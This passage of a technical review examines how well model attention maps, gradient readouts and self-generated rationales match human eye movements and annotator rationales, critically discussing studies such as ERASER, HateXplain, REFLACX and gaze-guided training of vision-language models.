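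This is weak evidence that the shortcut is harmless. Training lasted only 60 steps, with one run for each version. On the reworded questions, the two copies were right 21.2% and 23.3% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so they are a poor test of how models do the task.

The design may also have missed the shortcut. The restored option was one of the wrong answers, which a language model had written, so there is no obvious reason that a model trained to pick original text would have picked it. A more direct test would leave the right option in its original wording in half the questions, reword it in the other half, and compare accuracy between the two halves.

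## Human eye movements and vision-language models

An eye tracker uses a camera to calculate where on a screen a person is looking, often 1,000 times a second or more. When a person looks at a picture, their eye rests on one spot for about 200 milliseconds, a pause called a fixation, and then jumps to the next (Pani and Yang, 2025, *Gaze-VLM*). Software reduces the recording to a list of fixations, each with a position, a start time and a duration.

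To compare this list with a model's attention map, researchers turn it into a heatmap. They place a blurred spot at every fixation, make it stronger the longer the fixation lasted, and add the spots together:

$$H(z) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i d_i \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z - g_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $g_i$ and $d_i$ are the position and duration of fixation $i$, $\sigma$ is the width of the spots, and $Z$ makes the whole map add up to 1. The width allows for uncertainty about exactly where the person was looking. The heatmap keeps the places but loses the order, so someone who reads a chart's legend before its curve can produce the same heatmap as someone who does the reverse.

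### Looking without noticing

People can look straight at something and miss it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Of 24 radiologists, 20 missed it, and more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it. People also pick up some information from the edge of their vision, where an eye tracker records no fixation.

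Gaze is a weaker annotation than an outline. A radiologist who outlines a region has decided that it shows the disease, but a person may fixate on a region because they found the evidence there, were ruling something out, or were moving their eyes across it to look elsewhere. Attention maps have a similar weakness, so agreement between gaze and an attention map does not establish what produced the answer.

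### Mouse strokes and clicks before gaze

Large-scale eye tracking was expensive, so the first big comparisons used substitutes. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) showed online workers a blurred photograph, a question about it and the correct answer. The workers used the mouse to sharpen the parts that someone else would need to answer the question. Other people then answered from the partly sharpened photographs and got 78.7% right, compared with 80.0% for the originals. The sharpened regions were therefore nearly enough for people to answer the questions, which may not be true of the regions highlighted in a gaze heatmap.

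Das and colleagues measured the rank correlation between these maps and the attention maps of two question-answering models. The models scored between 0.25 and 0.26, while different people's maps correlated with one another at 0.62. A program that predicts where people look when they have no question to answer scored 0.50, even though it gives the same map for an image whatever the question.

Much of that program's score came from favouring the centre of the picture. A map that only favoured the centre had a correlation of 0.46 with the human maps. When Das and colleagues kept only the human maps that had no positive correlation with the centre, the program's correlation fell to −0.06, while the best of the models' maps scored 0.11. The models' attention did follow the question slightly, but the centre bias in the full set of human maps had obscured this.

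Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used clicks from a game in which players revealed the parts of a picture that would help a partner recognise the object. They correlated the clicks with the gradient maps of 84 image networks and divided each correlation by 0.66, the agreement between two halves of the players. The best-aligned network reached 38% of this ceiling. Among networks more accurate than that one, alignment fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate network, with 85.8% on ImageNet, reached only 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Half of the networks did no better than the average of all the click maps, used as one fixed map for every picture.

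Some of the fall in alignment may come from the readout, the plain gradient, which did poorly when Kim and colleagues tested it on classifiers whose evidence they knew. The trade-off between alignment and accuracy is also avoidable, since both rose when Fel and colleagues trained four networks to match the clicks.

### Four captioning models and 49 people

*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) compares models that differ only in their design against real human gaze. The researchers recorded the gaze of 49 people as they looked at 200 photographs from COCO, each with at least one person in it. In the Describe task, 22 participants described the scene. In the Social task, the other 27 chose a person in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to.

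The team trained four captioning models for the same two tasks. Each has an encoder, which turns the photograph into a grid of 196 patches, and a decoder, which writes the caption one word at a time and reweights the patches for each word. The encoder was either a convolutional network (CNN), which scans the image with small filters, or a vision transformer (ViT), which compares patches with one another. The decoder was either an LSTM, an older design that carries memory from word to word, or a Transformer, the design used in current language models. The team trained all four models on the same data with the same settings.

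For each participant and photograph, Christian and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the gaze heatmap and the model's attention averaged over the words of the caption. The correlation between pairs of people was only 0.272 in the Social task and 0.248 in the Describe task, and the researchers use these values as the human ceiling. The table also gives the effective number of patches that share the attention, $196^{H}$, where $H$ is the map's entropy as a fraction of its maximum. The last column is the correlation between the maps for the two tasks on the same photograph.

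| Map | Share of ceiling, Social | Share of ceiling, Describe | Effective patches | Similarity between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN with LSTM | 88.8% | 89.0% | about 195 | 0.745 |
| ViT with LSTM | 81.3% | 82.5% | about 195 | 0.767 |
| CNN with Transformer | 73.8% | 60.3% | 91 to 118 | 0.344 |
| ViT with Transformer | 56.6% | 46.8% | 121 to 148 | 0.349 |
| People's gaze | 100% | 100% | 18 to 26 | 0.658 |

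The choice of decoder explained 43% of the variation in alignment across participants, and the choice of encoder explained 9%. But the LSTM maps that matched gaze best were almost flat, with some attention on nearly every patch, and rank correlation does not penalise flat maps. Flatness does not explain the whole difference, because each LSTM also beat the Transformer with the same encoder on five other scores and when each map was given the amount of blur that most favoured it.

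The LSTM maps also changed less between the tasks than people's gaze did, while the Transformer maps changed far more. By the study's own figures, the LSTMs came closer to the human value of 0.658, but Christian and colleagues count the Transformers' larger change as a strength.

### The choice of attention head

An LSTM decoder of this kind produces one attention map per word, but the Transformer decoders produce 32, from eight "heads" in each of four layers. Christian and colleagues reported the head that best matched the gaze recordings. Picking the highest of 32 scores exaggerates the match, because the top score is usually due in part to chance agreement on those particular photographs.

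They used cross-validation to limit how much choosing the best head could inflate the correlations. They divided the photographs into five groups, chose the head on four of them, scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group. For each Transformer in each task, they chose the same head all five times. They estimate that choosing the head on all the photographs at once would have raised a correlation by at most 0.003.

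Cross-validation corrects the score but doesn't make the chosen head representative. The other 31 heads may attend elsewhere and matter more to the caption. In this study, selecting the head favoured the Transformers, but they still scored lower, so a typical head would probably have shown a wider gap.

### What 89% of the ceiling means

The ceiling is lower than it sounds. One person's gaze is a poor prediction of another's, because both contain personal detours. An ideal map of what people have in common would do better. If each person's map consists of a shared part and unrelated personal variation, and two people correlate at $r$, then the shared part alone correlates with each person at

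$$\sqrt{r} = \sqrt{0.272} \approx 0.52.$$

The best model's correlation in the Social task was 0.243, which is 89% of 0.272 but only 47% of 0.52. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations, but it shows how a diffuse map could approach or even exceed the human ceiling without predicting gaze especially well.

The choice of ceiling also makes old and new results look more different than they are. In the study by Fel and colleagues, 38% of the 0.66 ceiling is a correlation of about 0.25, and Das and colleagues measured correlations of up to 0.26. The pictures, tasks and human maps differ too much for a direct comparison, but these correlations are no evidence of a rise from 38% to 89%.

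Simple maps did about as well as the captioning models. Christian and colleagues averaged the gaze on the other 199 photographs to get a map of where people tend to look in general, mostly near the centre. They also scored COCO's existing outlines of people, and two large vision-language models, Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B. Then they repeated the comparison with a partial correlation that controls for the general map. These are the shares of the human ceiling before and after the correction:

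| Map | Social | Social, corrected | Describe | Describe, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN with LSTM | 89% | 68% | 89% | 54% |
| General gaze map | 74% | −2% | 94% | −3% |
| Outlines of people | 98% | 92% | 80% | 72% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86% | 78% | 94% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76% | 54% | 66% | 32% |

In the Describe task, a map that ignores the photograph matched gaze better than any of the four trained models, as did the outlines of people in the Social task. After the correction, all four models' attention still aligned somewhat with gaze, so it was responding to the particular photograph. The LSTMs remained better aligned than the Transformers, although the difference was no longer statistically clear for the CNN encoder in the Describe task.

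Molmo was level with the best trained model before the correction and well ahead of it afterwards. Its decoder is also a Transformer, so the weak results of the two small Transformers do not show that Transformer decoders match gaze poorly. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that their decoders differed in size and depth as well as in type.

They also used the attention maps to predict brain activity in an existing set of scans. The encoder affected how well the maps predicted this activity, while the decoder had no overall effect. A model can therefore resemble people by one measure and not by another, but the two results are hard to compare because the people in the scanner kept their eyes on the centre of the picture.

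### Training a model on where people look

Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, asked whether gaze could improve a model as well as test it. They recorded 7,109 trials from 58 people who answered questions about charts, counted objects and searched crowded pictures. The model writes a reasoning trace that gives image coordinates for each piece of evidence, and the researchers compare those points, rather than the model's attention, with the human fixations.

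Their score is in bits per fixation. They blur the model's points into a map $q$, mix in some of a uniform map $u$ so that a distant fixation does not ruin the score, and compute

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{q(h_j)}{u},$$

where $h_1, \dots, h_N$ are the human fixations. A fixation where the model's map is twice as dense as a uniform map adds one bit, and one where it is half as dense subtracts one. A score of 0 is no better than spreading the points evenly, and a score of 1 means that the map is typically twice as dense where people looked. Sarch and colleagues set the amount of blur on 336 trials and scored the models on 362 others.

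The human reference was 1.97 bits, or nearly four times the uniform density. It comes from comparing alternate fixations of the same person on the same trial, so it is a stricter ceiling than agreement between two people.

To make training examples, a large model wrote reasoning traces for the recorded trials under different rules about the fixations. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then learned from the traces but never received fixations when answering. Before this training, its accuracy averaged 55.5% on six benchmarks and its alignment was 0.46 bits. The last two columns show the results after further reinforcement learning, which rewarded right answers and correct formatting but did not use gaze.

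| Condition | Use of fixations in the example traces | Accuracy | Bits per fixation | Accuracy after reinforcement | Bits after reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-Gaze | None | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| Shuffled | A step for every fixation, taken from another trial | 55.8% | 0.01 | not tested | not tested |
| Gaze-All | A step for every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| Gaze-Subset | Steps at selected fixations only | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
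| GGR (Gaze-Guided Reasoner) | Hints that the large model may ignore or add to | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |

The Gaze-All and Shuffled models differ only in whether the fixations they were trained on belong to the right picture. Their accuracy differs by 0.1 percentage points, but their alignment differs by more than one bit. Gaze-All was slightly better at counting and slightly worse at visual search. Accuracy alone would not have revealed that Shuffled had learned from fixations on the wrong pictures.

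Shuffled also serves as a rough baseline. It was trained on points where people had looked in other pictures, and it scored almost zero. A general preference for certain parts of the screen therefore seems to add little to this score, unlike in the captioning study.

Explaining every fixation, which Sarch and colleagues call Gaze-All, made the model much less accurate than using no gaze at all. They found that it often led to confusion and loops. People return to the same place partly because they can't hold everything in memory, and a model that copies this habit checks the same regions repeatedly.

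Gaze did help when it was only a hint, as GGR was 1.1 points more accurate than No-Gaze after the first stage of training. Shuffling GGR's hints lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 63.4% and alignment from 0.84 to 0.68 bits. The drop in alignment is small compared with Gaze-All's, probably because the large model was instructed, for GGR, to rely on the picture wherever the fixations disagreed with it. After reinforcement learning, GGR and No-Gaze were equally accurate.

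### Alignment that nobody trained for

Reinforcement learning without gaze raised the alignment of GGR from 0.84 to 1.15 bits and that of No-Gaze from 0.71 to 0.99, but did not change that of Gaze-All. The No-Gaze result is the most informative as a held-out check, because that model's training never used gaze. The other two were trained on gaze, so their high alignment partly shows that the training worked.

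No-Gaze was rewarded for right answers, and its points moved closer to where people had looked. This gain suggests that people's fixations mark useful evidence, at least in tasks where the answer depends on a few small places. But part of the gain came from covering more of the picture. The share of human fixations near one of No-Gaze's points rose from 38.2% to 52.0%, while the share of its points near a fixation hardly changed (78.2% to 79.8%). GGR showed the same pattern. A model that mentions more places will land near more fixations, even if its answer depended on only some of them.

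Gaze also improved the match between the written claims and the coordinates. Sarch and colleagues had another AI model, GPT-6.1-Sol, judge 1,500 outputs from each version. After reinforcement learning, the picture supported the claim and the point was on or near the right object in 74.9% of GGR's outputs and 70.5% of No-Gaze's. Two people who judged a sample agreed with GPT-6.1-Sol about 85% of the time. GGR's traces are therefore somewhat easier to check against the picture, although its answers are no more accurate.

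Sarch and colleagues also show a few examples in which the model's internal attention falls on the parts of the image whose coordinates it is writing. Covering those parts would better test whether its answers depend on them.

### Radiologists' gaze during dictation

Both teams recorded gaze for their own experiments. The REFLACX dataset comes closer to true reuse. It pairs radiologists' eye movements with the reports they dictated, as a way of locating disease (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities*). According to *Seeing through experts' eyes*, it contains 3,032 recordings from five radiologists, covering 2,616 chest X-rays.

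Some of the same researchers used the recordings to examine X-ray classifiers in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021). They trained the classifiers on diagnostic labels alone and kept every patient from the eye-tracking study out of the training data. They then compared the classifiers' heat maps with the radiologists' gaze on 91 X-rays that all five radiologists had read.

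At first the comparison seemed useless. One radiologist's gaze had a correlation of 0.632 with the average of the other four, and a plain outline of the lung area scored 0.637. Radiologists spend most of their time looking at the lungs, so anything that marks the lungs does well. The researchers therefore subtracted each map's correlation with the average gaze over all the X-rays, which they had aligned to the position of the patient's lungs and heart:

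$$s = r(\text{map}, \text{gaze}) - r(\text{map}, \text{average gaze}).$$

The lung outline's score fell to −0.187, while the radiologists scored 0.028 and the best Grad-CAM map scored 0.029. The paper concludes that heat maps can be as similar to a radiologist's gaze as another radiologist's is. This holds for this score, but both values are barely above zero, and on a second corrected score the radiologists were clearly ahead (0.558 against 0.529, where 0.5 is chance). The Grad-CAM map was also the best of eight that the researchers tried on the same 91 X-rays.

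The two networks, one with a built-in attention mechanism and one without, were almost equally accurate, with areas under the curve of 0.769 and 0.774. Before the correction, the network without the mechanism matched gaze better (0.437 against 0.343), but after it, the network with the mechanism did (0.029 against −0.067). Accuracy and the uncorrected scores had not shown that the map from the network without the mechanism mostly marked the places where radiologists always look, while the other network's map responded slightly more to the individual patient.

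The comparison can't show which evidence supported a particular diagnosis, because the best map gave equal weight to the heat maps for all 14 labels, including findings the patient did not have, and the gaze data covered the entire reading.

Lee, Go and colleagues (2026), in *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography*, examined 987 findings from REFLACX that radiologists had both mentioned and marked with an ellipse. In 99.5% of cases the radiologist had looked inside the marked region at least once, but the gaze heatmap for the whole reading peaked there in only 40.6%. A map of where each finding usually occurs, made without any gaze data, did better (50.4%). If a classifier's heatmap peaked on the disease every time, it would therefore fail to match the peak of the radiologist's gaze in most cases.

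The dictation helps separate the findings. When Lee and colleagues kept only the fixations from 1.5 seconds before the relevant sentence until its end, the peak fell inside the region in 62.1% of cases. Adding the finding's usual position and words such as "left" or "upper" raised this to 79.2%. The usual positions came from other patients' ellipses, so the improved map reflects more than gaze.

Several newer models use such recordings for training. *Seeing through experts' eyes* describes a model trained on 2,442 of the REFLACX recordings, and Pani and Yang penalised their model when its attention departed from people's gaze in videos. Agreement with gaze is a training target for these models, so it is no longer an independent check.

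### Gaze alignment and right answers

Better alignment doesn't reliably come with more accurate answers. Fel and colleagues found that among the more accurate networks, alignment fell as accuracy rose. Sarch and colleagues also trained a comparison model with reinforcement learning but no gaze data. It reached 66.7% accuracy with an alignment of 0.60 bits, while Gaze-All reached 65.3% accuracy with 1.03 bits.

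A model can also attend to the right place and answer wrongly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used questions about pictures in which people had marked the evidence. In several families of vision-language models, the deeper layers gave the marked regions much more attention than the rest of the picture, whether or not the answer was correct. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports the same for pictures with altered details, such as animals with three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the altered part and still gave a wrong answer, apparently because it relied on what such animals normally look like.

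Liu and colleagues then highlighted the regions the deeper layers had attended to and asked the questions again. Accuracy rose across the models they tested, so the regions contained useful evidence that the models had not fully used. "Seeing" may still be too strong a word for the original attention, since Sadanandan and Behzadan found that attention on X-rays was only weakly related to which patches affected the answer.

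Gaze data can therefore be used to check where a model attends, provided that the comparison corrects for the places where people look in every picture. An intervention test is needed to determine whether the model used what it attended to. Judging the quality of its reasoning requires annotations that record why a person chose an answer, not only where they looked.

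## Words that annotators marked as their reasons

Annotators select the words in a rationale deliberately, so a rationale is closer than an eye movement to a record of why someone chose an answer. Researchers originally collected rationales to train better text classifiers, starting with film reviews in 2007. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gathered seven existing English collections into one benchmark for testing what models rely on. The collections include film reviews, reports of clinical trials, commonsense questions (CoS-E), questions about short texts (MultiRC) and pairs of sentences (e-SNLI), where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

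Annotators agreed fairly well about which words to mark. In the six collections that report agreement, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.62 and 0.85. Some of these figures are inflated because they compare each annotator with a majority vote that includes the annotator's own marks.

### The scores for one short review

ERASER's main agreement score compares the words that a readout selects, $M$, with the words that people marked, $H$:

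$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|M \cap H|}{|M| + |H|}.$$

A stricter version compares whole stretches of text. It counts a selected stretch as correct only if its intersection over union with a marked stretch is above 0.5, and computes $F_1$ from these matches.

The two erasure scores ignore the human marks and test the readout on the model. If $p(x)$ is the model's probability for its original answer to the text $x$, and $r$ is the set of selected words,

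$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r \text{ alone}).$$

A faithful readout should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the words that mattered lowers the answer's probability. It should have *low* sufficiency, because those words alone should support the answer almost as well as the full text does.

For example, a classifier might label the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb and deeply moving" as positive. An annotator marks "acting is superb" and "deeply moving", and the readout selects "is superb and deeply moving". Each selection has five words and they share four, so $F_1 = 8/10 = 0.80$. Five words chosen at random from the twelve would average 0.42. On the stricter version the readout scores 0, because its single stretch has an intersection over union of only 0.40 with "deeply moving" and 0.33 with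 "acting is superb".

Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for the whole review, 0.25 for the leftover text, "The plot is thin but the acting", and 0.96 for the selected words alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.65 and sufficiency is −0.06, and both suggest that the readout is faithful. But the leftover text is a broken sentence, which may itself affect the classifier's output. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also report the scores for randomly chosen words.

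### Agreement with people and effect on the model

Some readouts score every word instead of selecting a few. For these, DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the marked words rank above the others. They averaged comprehensiveness over removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. The table compares readouts of the same classifier on each collection. LIME, one of the readouts, removes random sets of words and fits a simple model to the changes in the output.

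| Readout | Agreement, film reviews | Comprehensiveness, film reviews | Agreement, e-SNLI | Comprehensiveness, e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.395 | 0.105 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.416 | 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.513 | 0.437 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.357 | 0.081 |

On film reviews, the readout that agreed best with the annotators scored lowest on comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing the chosen words changes the classifier's output, and the readout that agreed worst scored highest. On e-SNLI, agreement and comprehensiveness ranked the readouts in the same order. LIME may have an advantage in comprehensiveness because it also works by removing words, but that doesn't explain why attention matched the annotators better on reviews. Agreement with a rationale therefore measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

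Agreement scores need to be compared with chance here too. On the commonsense questions, attention scored 0.606 and random numbers scored 0.594, while the gradient and LIME scored below random. On the long trial reports, random numbers scored 0.014.

### When agreement can expose a shortcut

Agreement is more informative if the readout is faithful by design. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, trained a classifier that makes a prediction from each sentence of a text separately and gives the most confident prediction as its answer. The selected sentence is the only part of the text used to make that prediction.

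In MultiRC, the annotated evidence always includes at least two sentences, so one sentence should not be enough to answer a question. But the single-sentence classifier got 66.8% of the answers right, while BERT, an early language model, got 67.7% right when it read the whole text. Always choosing the more common answer would have scored 57.2%. The selected sentences often shared words with the question and the proposed answer, which suggests that both models could partly rely on matching words.

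Glockner and colleagues then checked whether BERT succeeded on the same questions. On 2,314 questions that three versions of the single-sentence classifier all answered correctly, BERT's F1 score was 93.3 out of 100. On 641 questions that none of them could answer, it was 11.8. The rationales showed that these questions were supposed to require several sentences, which accuracy alone could not have shown.

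A version that could select two sentences and was also trained on the rationales gave both the right answer and the complete rationale in only 7.1% of cases. This measure is somewhat harsh, since more than a quarter of the training questions need three or more sentences, which is more than this version could select.

Hate speech is a harder case. A classifier may learn to treat a group's name as a sign of hatred, whatever the post says about the group. This shortcut will be visible if annotators mark only the insult, because a faithful readout will highlight the name and won't overlap with their marks. But if they mark the name as well, the same readout will look plausible.

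*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, with labels, rationales and the groups each post targets. The three most common content words in the rationales for hateful posts were all terms for groups, two of them slurs. The rationales therefore can't reliably distinguish a classifier that recognises abuse from one that reacts to group terms.

The record of targeted groups allows a better test. Mathew and colleagues checked whether classifiers ranked abusive posts that don't mention a given group above harmless posts that do. BERT's area under the curve was 0.709, averaged across groups with extra weight on those with the worst results. It was 0.757 when the comparison was between abusive posts that mention the group and harmless posts that don't. The other three classifiers trained on labels alone also did worse on the first comparison, which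 would be expected if mentioning a group pushed them towards "abusive".

Mathew and colleagues conclude that accurate models do not necessarily give plausible explanations, but this depends on how agreement is scored. BERT was the most accurate of the four classifiers trained on labels alone. It had the lowest agreement with the annotators on whole stretches of text (0.130 with attention as the readout) and the highest on single words (0.497).

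### What the annotators were asked

Chiang and Lee (2022) report in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* that none of the seven ERASER collections documents both who the annotators were and exactly what they were asked. To find out how much this matters, they gave paid online workers seven different instructions for marking the same 100 sentences from film reviews. Three workers marked each sentence under each instruction, and all of them saw the correct label.

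The table shows how much text the workers marked and how closely three readouts of one classifier matched their marks. Each agreement score is the average kappa between a readout and whichever of the three workers it matched best. Integrated gradients adds up gradients between an empty input and the real one, and occlusion removes one word at a time.

| Instruction | Words marked | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
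|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support the label | 36% | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Words critical for predicting it | 29% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Parts that support the label | 32% | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Parts critical for predicting it | 38% | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Words whose removal would lower your confidence | 21% | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Support, with examples of short marks | 36% | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
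| Support, with examples of long marks | 45% | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

Integrated gradients beats the plain gradient under the removal instruction but clearly loses to it when the examples show long marks. The classifier and its heat maps were the same in both cases, so a researcher could reverse the ranking by rewording the request. On these sentences, workers also agreed with each other most under the removal instruction, but most of the findings did not carry over to commonsense questions.

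Careless work is a further problem. The instructions required workers to mark at least one word, but when Chiang and Lee accepted anyone with an approval rate above 80%, about 17% of submissions on the commonsense questions had no marks. They hand-picked workers for the comparison in the table.

Annotators who already know the label look for words that support it instead of judging the text. In the review above, "thin" counts against a positive label, so an annotator who has to support that label will leave it out. A classifier that correctly weighs the criticism against the praise then gets a lower score for doing so. Film reviews often contain evidence for both labels, which is also why Glockner and colleagues' single-sentence classifier got only 60.6% of them right, compared with 90.1% for BERT.

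For HateXplain, annotators marked words only in posts that a majority had already called hateful or offensive, so harmless posts have no rationales, just as healthy X-rays have no boxes. Mathew and colleagues could not always get the original annotators to do the marking, so some people may have justified a label they would not have chosen.

Seeing the label may have little effect on which words annotators mark in simple texts. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, compared language models with two sets of rationales for English film-review sentences. Annotators chose the label themselves for one set and were given it for the other. Kappa was between 0.4 and 0.6 for both sets. The comparison is rough because the sets used different sentences and annotators.

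The e-SNLI instructions also allowed annotators to highlight words only in the second sentence if the first neither implied nor contradicted it. But whether one sentence follows from another depends on both. A classifier that compared the two sentences would lose points when scored against these highlights, and one that ignored the first could get a perfect score.

Annotators may also mark all the evidence or just enough to justify the label. The marks on ERASER's film reviews were originally incomplete, so DeYoung and colleagues paid for fuller ones on the test reviews. In the example, if an annotator marked only the word "superb", the readout's $F_1$ would fall from 0.80 to 0.33, because four of the readout's five words would count as errors. The chance level would also fall, from 0.42 to 0.14.

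### Disagreement about reasons

In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare HateXplain with HateBRXplain, a collection of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Measure of agreement | HateXplain | HateBRXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Labels (alpha) | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Rationales (alpha) | 0.49 | 0.62 |
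| Intersection over union of the marked words | 0.35 | 0.67 |

HateBRXplain had two expert annotators and only two labels, while HateXplain had online workers and three labels, so the difference may come from the design as much as from the posts. (*Learning to Explain* (2026) lists 0.46 as HateXplain's agreement on rationales, but Mathew and colleagues appear to have reported that figure for labels.)

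Most researchers merge the annotators' marks into one rationale before computing a score. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) keeps every word that any annotator marked. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) keeps words that at least half of the annotators marked. HateXplain has two or three rationales per post. When a post has only two, one mark is enough to reach half, so both rules keep the same words.

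Merging annotators' rationales by majority vote can favour the shortcuts that the rationales should expose. In one post from Muscato and colleagues, which insults people who favour immigration, three annotators marked five, six and eight words. A majority vote keeps six words, including "immigration", "islamic" and "liberal". It drops "idiot", the plainest insult in the post, because only one annotator marked it. Against the majority rationale, a classifier that relied on "idiot" alone would score 0, and one that took the shortcut of relying on "immigration" and "islamic" would score 0.50.

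Muscato and colleagues trained classifiers on rationales that merged annotators' marks in different ways. On one text, a classifier trained on majority marks selected exactly the six words that a majority had marked. Another, trained on graded marks that record how many annotators chose each word, selected all nine words that anyone had marked. Each selection scores 1 against the kind of merged rationale its classifier was trained on and 0.80 against the other kind.

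They conclude that both kinds of metric generally favour graded or broader rationales. For one training method on HateXplain, graded marks raised word-level $F_1$ from 0.651 to 0.681, but with a different training formula it fell to 0.474. On HateBRXplain, majority marks did better than graded ones (0.745 against 0.655). Graded marks may help only on data where annotators disagree a lot, but two datasets are too few to establish that.

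On HateXplain, this method reached its highest intersection over union (0.557) when trained on randomly sampled words, compared with 0.539 when trained on majority marks. If the random words came from anywhere in the post, the score is a poor measure of whether a model has learned people's reasons.

The annotation software may affect which text annotators mark. In *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025) paired 186 Czech and Slovak claims with relevant documents. Two annotators from a pool of eight marked the evidence for each claim. Both followed the same guidelines, asking for the minimal text that supports or refutes the claim, but one used a custom tool and the other used Label Studio, a common annotation program.

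The two sets of marks had an average $F_1$ of 48 out of 100, and every language model in the study agreed better with the Label Studio set. Two models scored 55 and 56 against it, higher than the people scored against one another. Those scores exclude cases where a model failed to copy its evidence exactly from the document, and those cases may have been harder. A researcher with only one set would not have noticed these differences. Jarolím and colleagues did not establish why the sets differ. Different people did the marking in each pair, so the interface may not be the cause.

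### Language models that edit a text to change their own answer

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) used ERASER's film reviews and e-SNLI to test explanations from ten language models. The models are from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families and have between 1 billion and more than 70 billion parameters. Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible to get the opposite answer, and then classified the edited text.

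If the answer changed, the edit counted as faithful. The researchers also measured how many of the edits fell within the human rationale:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{edits inside the rationale}}{\text{all edits}}.$$

In the review above, replacing "superb" with "dull" and "moving" with "tedious" would give a precision of 1. Replacing "plot" with "story" as well would lower it to 2/3.

Larger models did better on both measures. Model size correlated with the share of answers that changed (0.87) and with precision (0.78). Each doubling in size was associated with a 12 percentage point rise in the share of changed answers. Kalyvas and colleagues take this to mean that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions.

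A simpler explanation is general skill with language. A model that writes well can turn a positive review into a negative one, and a model that classifies well will then recognise it as negative. Neither step requires knowing why the model gave its first answer. One could test this by having each model classify texts edited by another model of similar size. If those edits changed its answer as often as its own edits did, the result would reflect general skill.

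Comparing the prompts is more informative about the overlap score. When the model first named the key words behind its answer and then edited them, precision rose but the share of answers that changed fell. The explanations looked more like people's reasons but had less effect on the model. Part of the drop may come from smaller edits, which are less likely to change an answer.

### Longer texts and masked rationales

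Film reviews are easy because the evidence is often a few emotional words. Brandl and Eberle also tested four open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on news articles about forced labour and on claims about climate change. When a model classified a text correctly, they asked it to mark the relevant words.

For signs of excessive overtime in the news articles, the models' kappa with the human rationales was between 0.21 and 0.48. For abuse of vulnerability, a vaguer category, it was only 0.12 to 0.17. On the climate claims it was between 0.12 and 0.24, but the annotators' average kappa with one another was only 0.36. The best model's 0.24 was therefore about two thirds of the way from chance to the human level.

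On the film-review sentences and the news articles, Brandl and Eberle also masked words and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. Masking the words people had marked tests directly whether the model relied on them, without any readout. Those words affected the answers, and the words the models had marked affected the answers at least as much, especially when only the first tenth of the text was masked.

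Brandl and Eberle conclude that the models' own marks are more faithful than attribution methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which often highlighted formatting markers instead of content. But the comparison is uneven. For the human and model marks, they found the most damaging words by trial and masked those first, while they masked the attribution methods' words in order of the methods' scores. The effect was weaker when they masked the models' marks in random order.

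Brandl and Eberle warn that the models may have seen the film-review sentences, and possibly the rationales, during training. The same doubt applies to ERASER, because DeYoung and colleagues published its test sets together with the human marks. A recent language model could have learned from those marks which words people choose, in which case its agreement with the marks would no longer be a held-out check.

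## Marked source passages and the citations of language models

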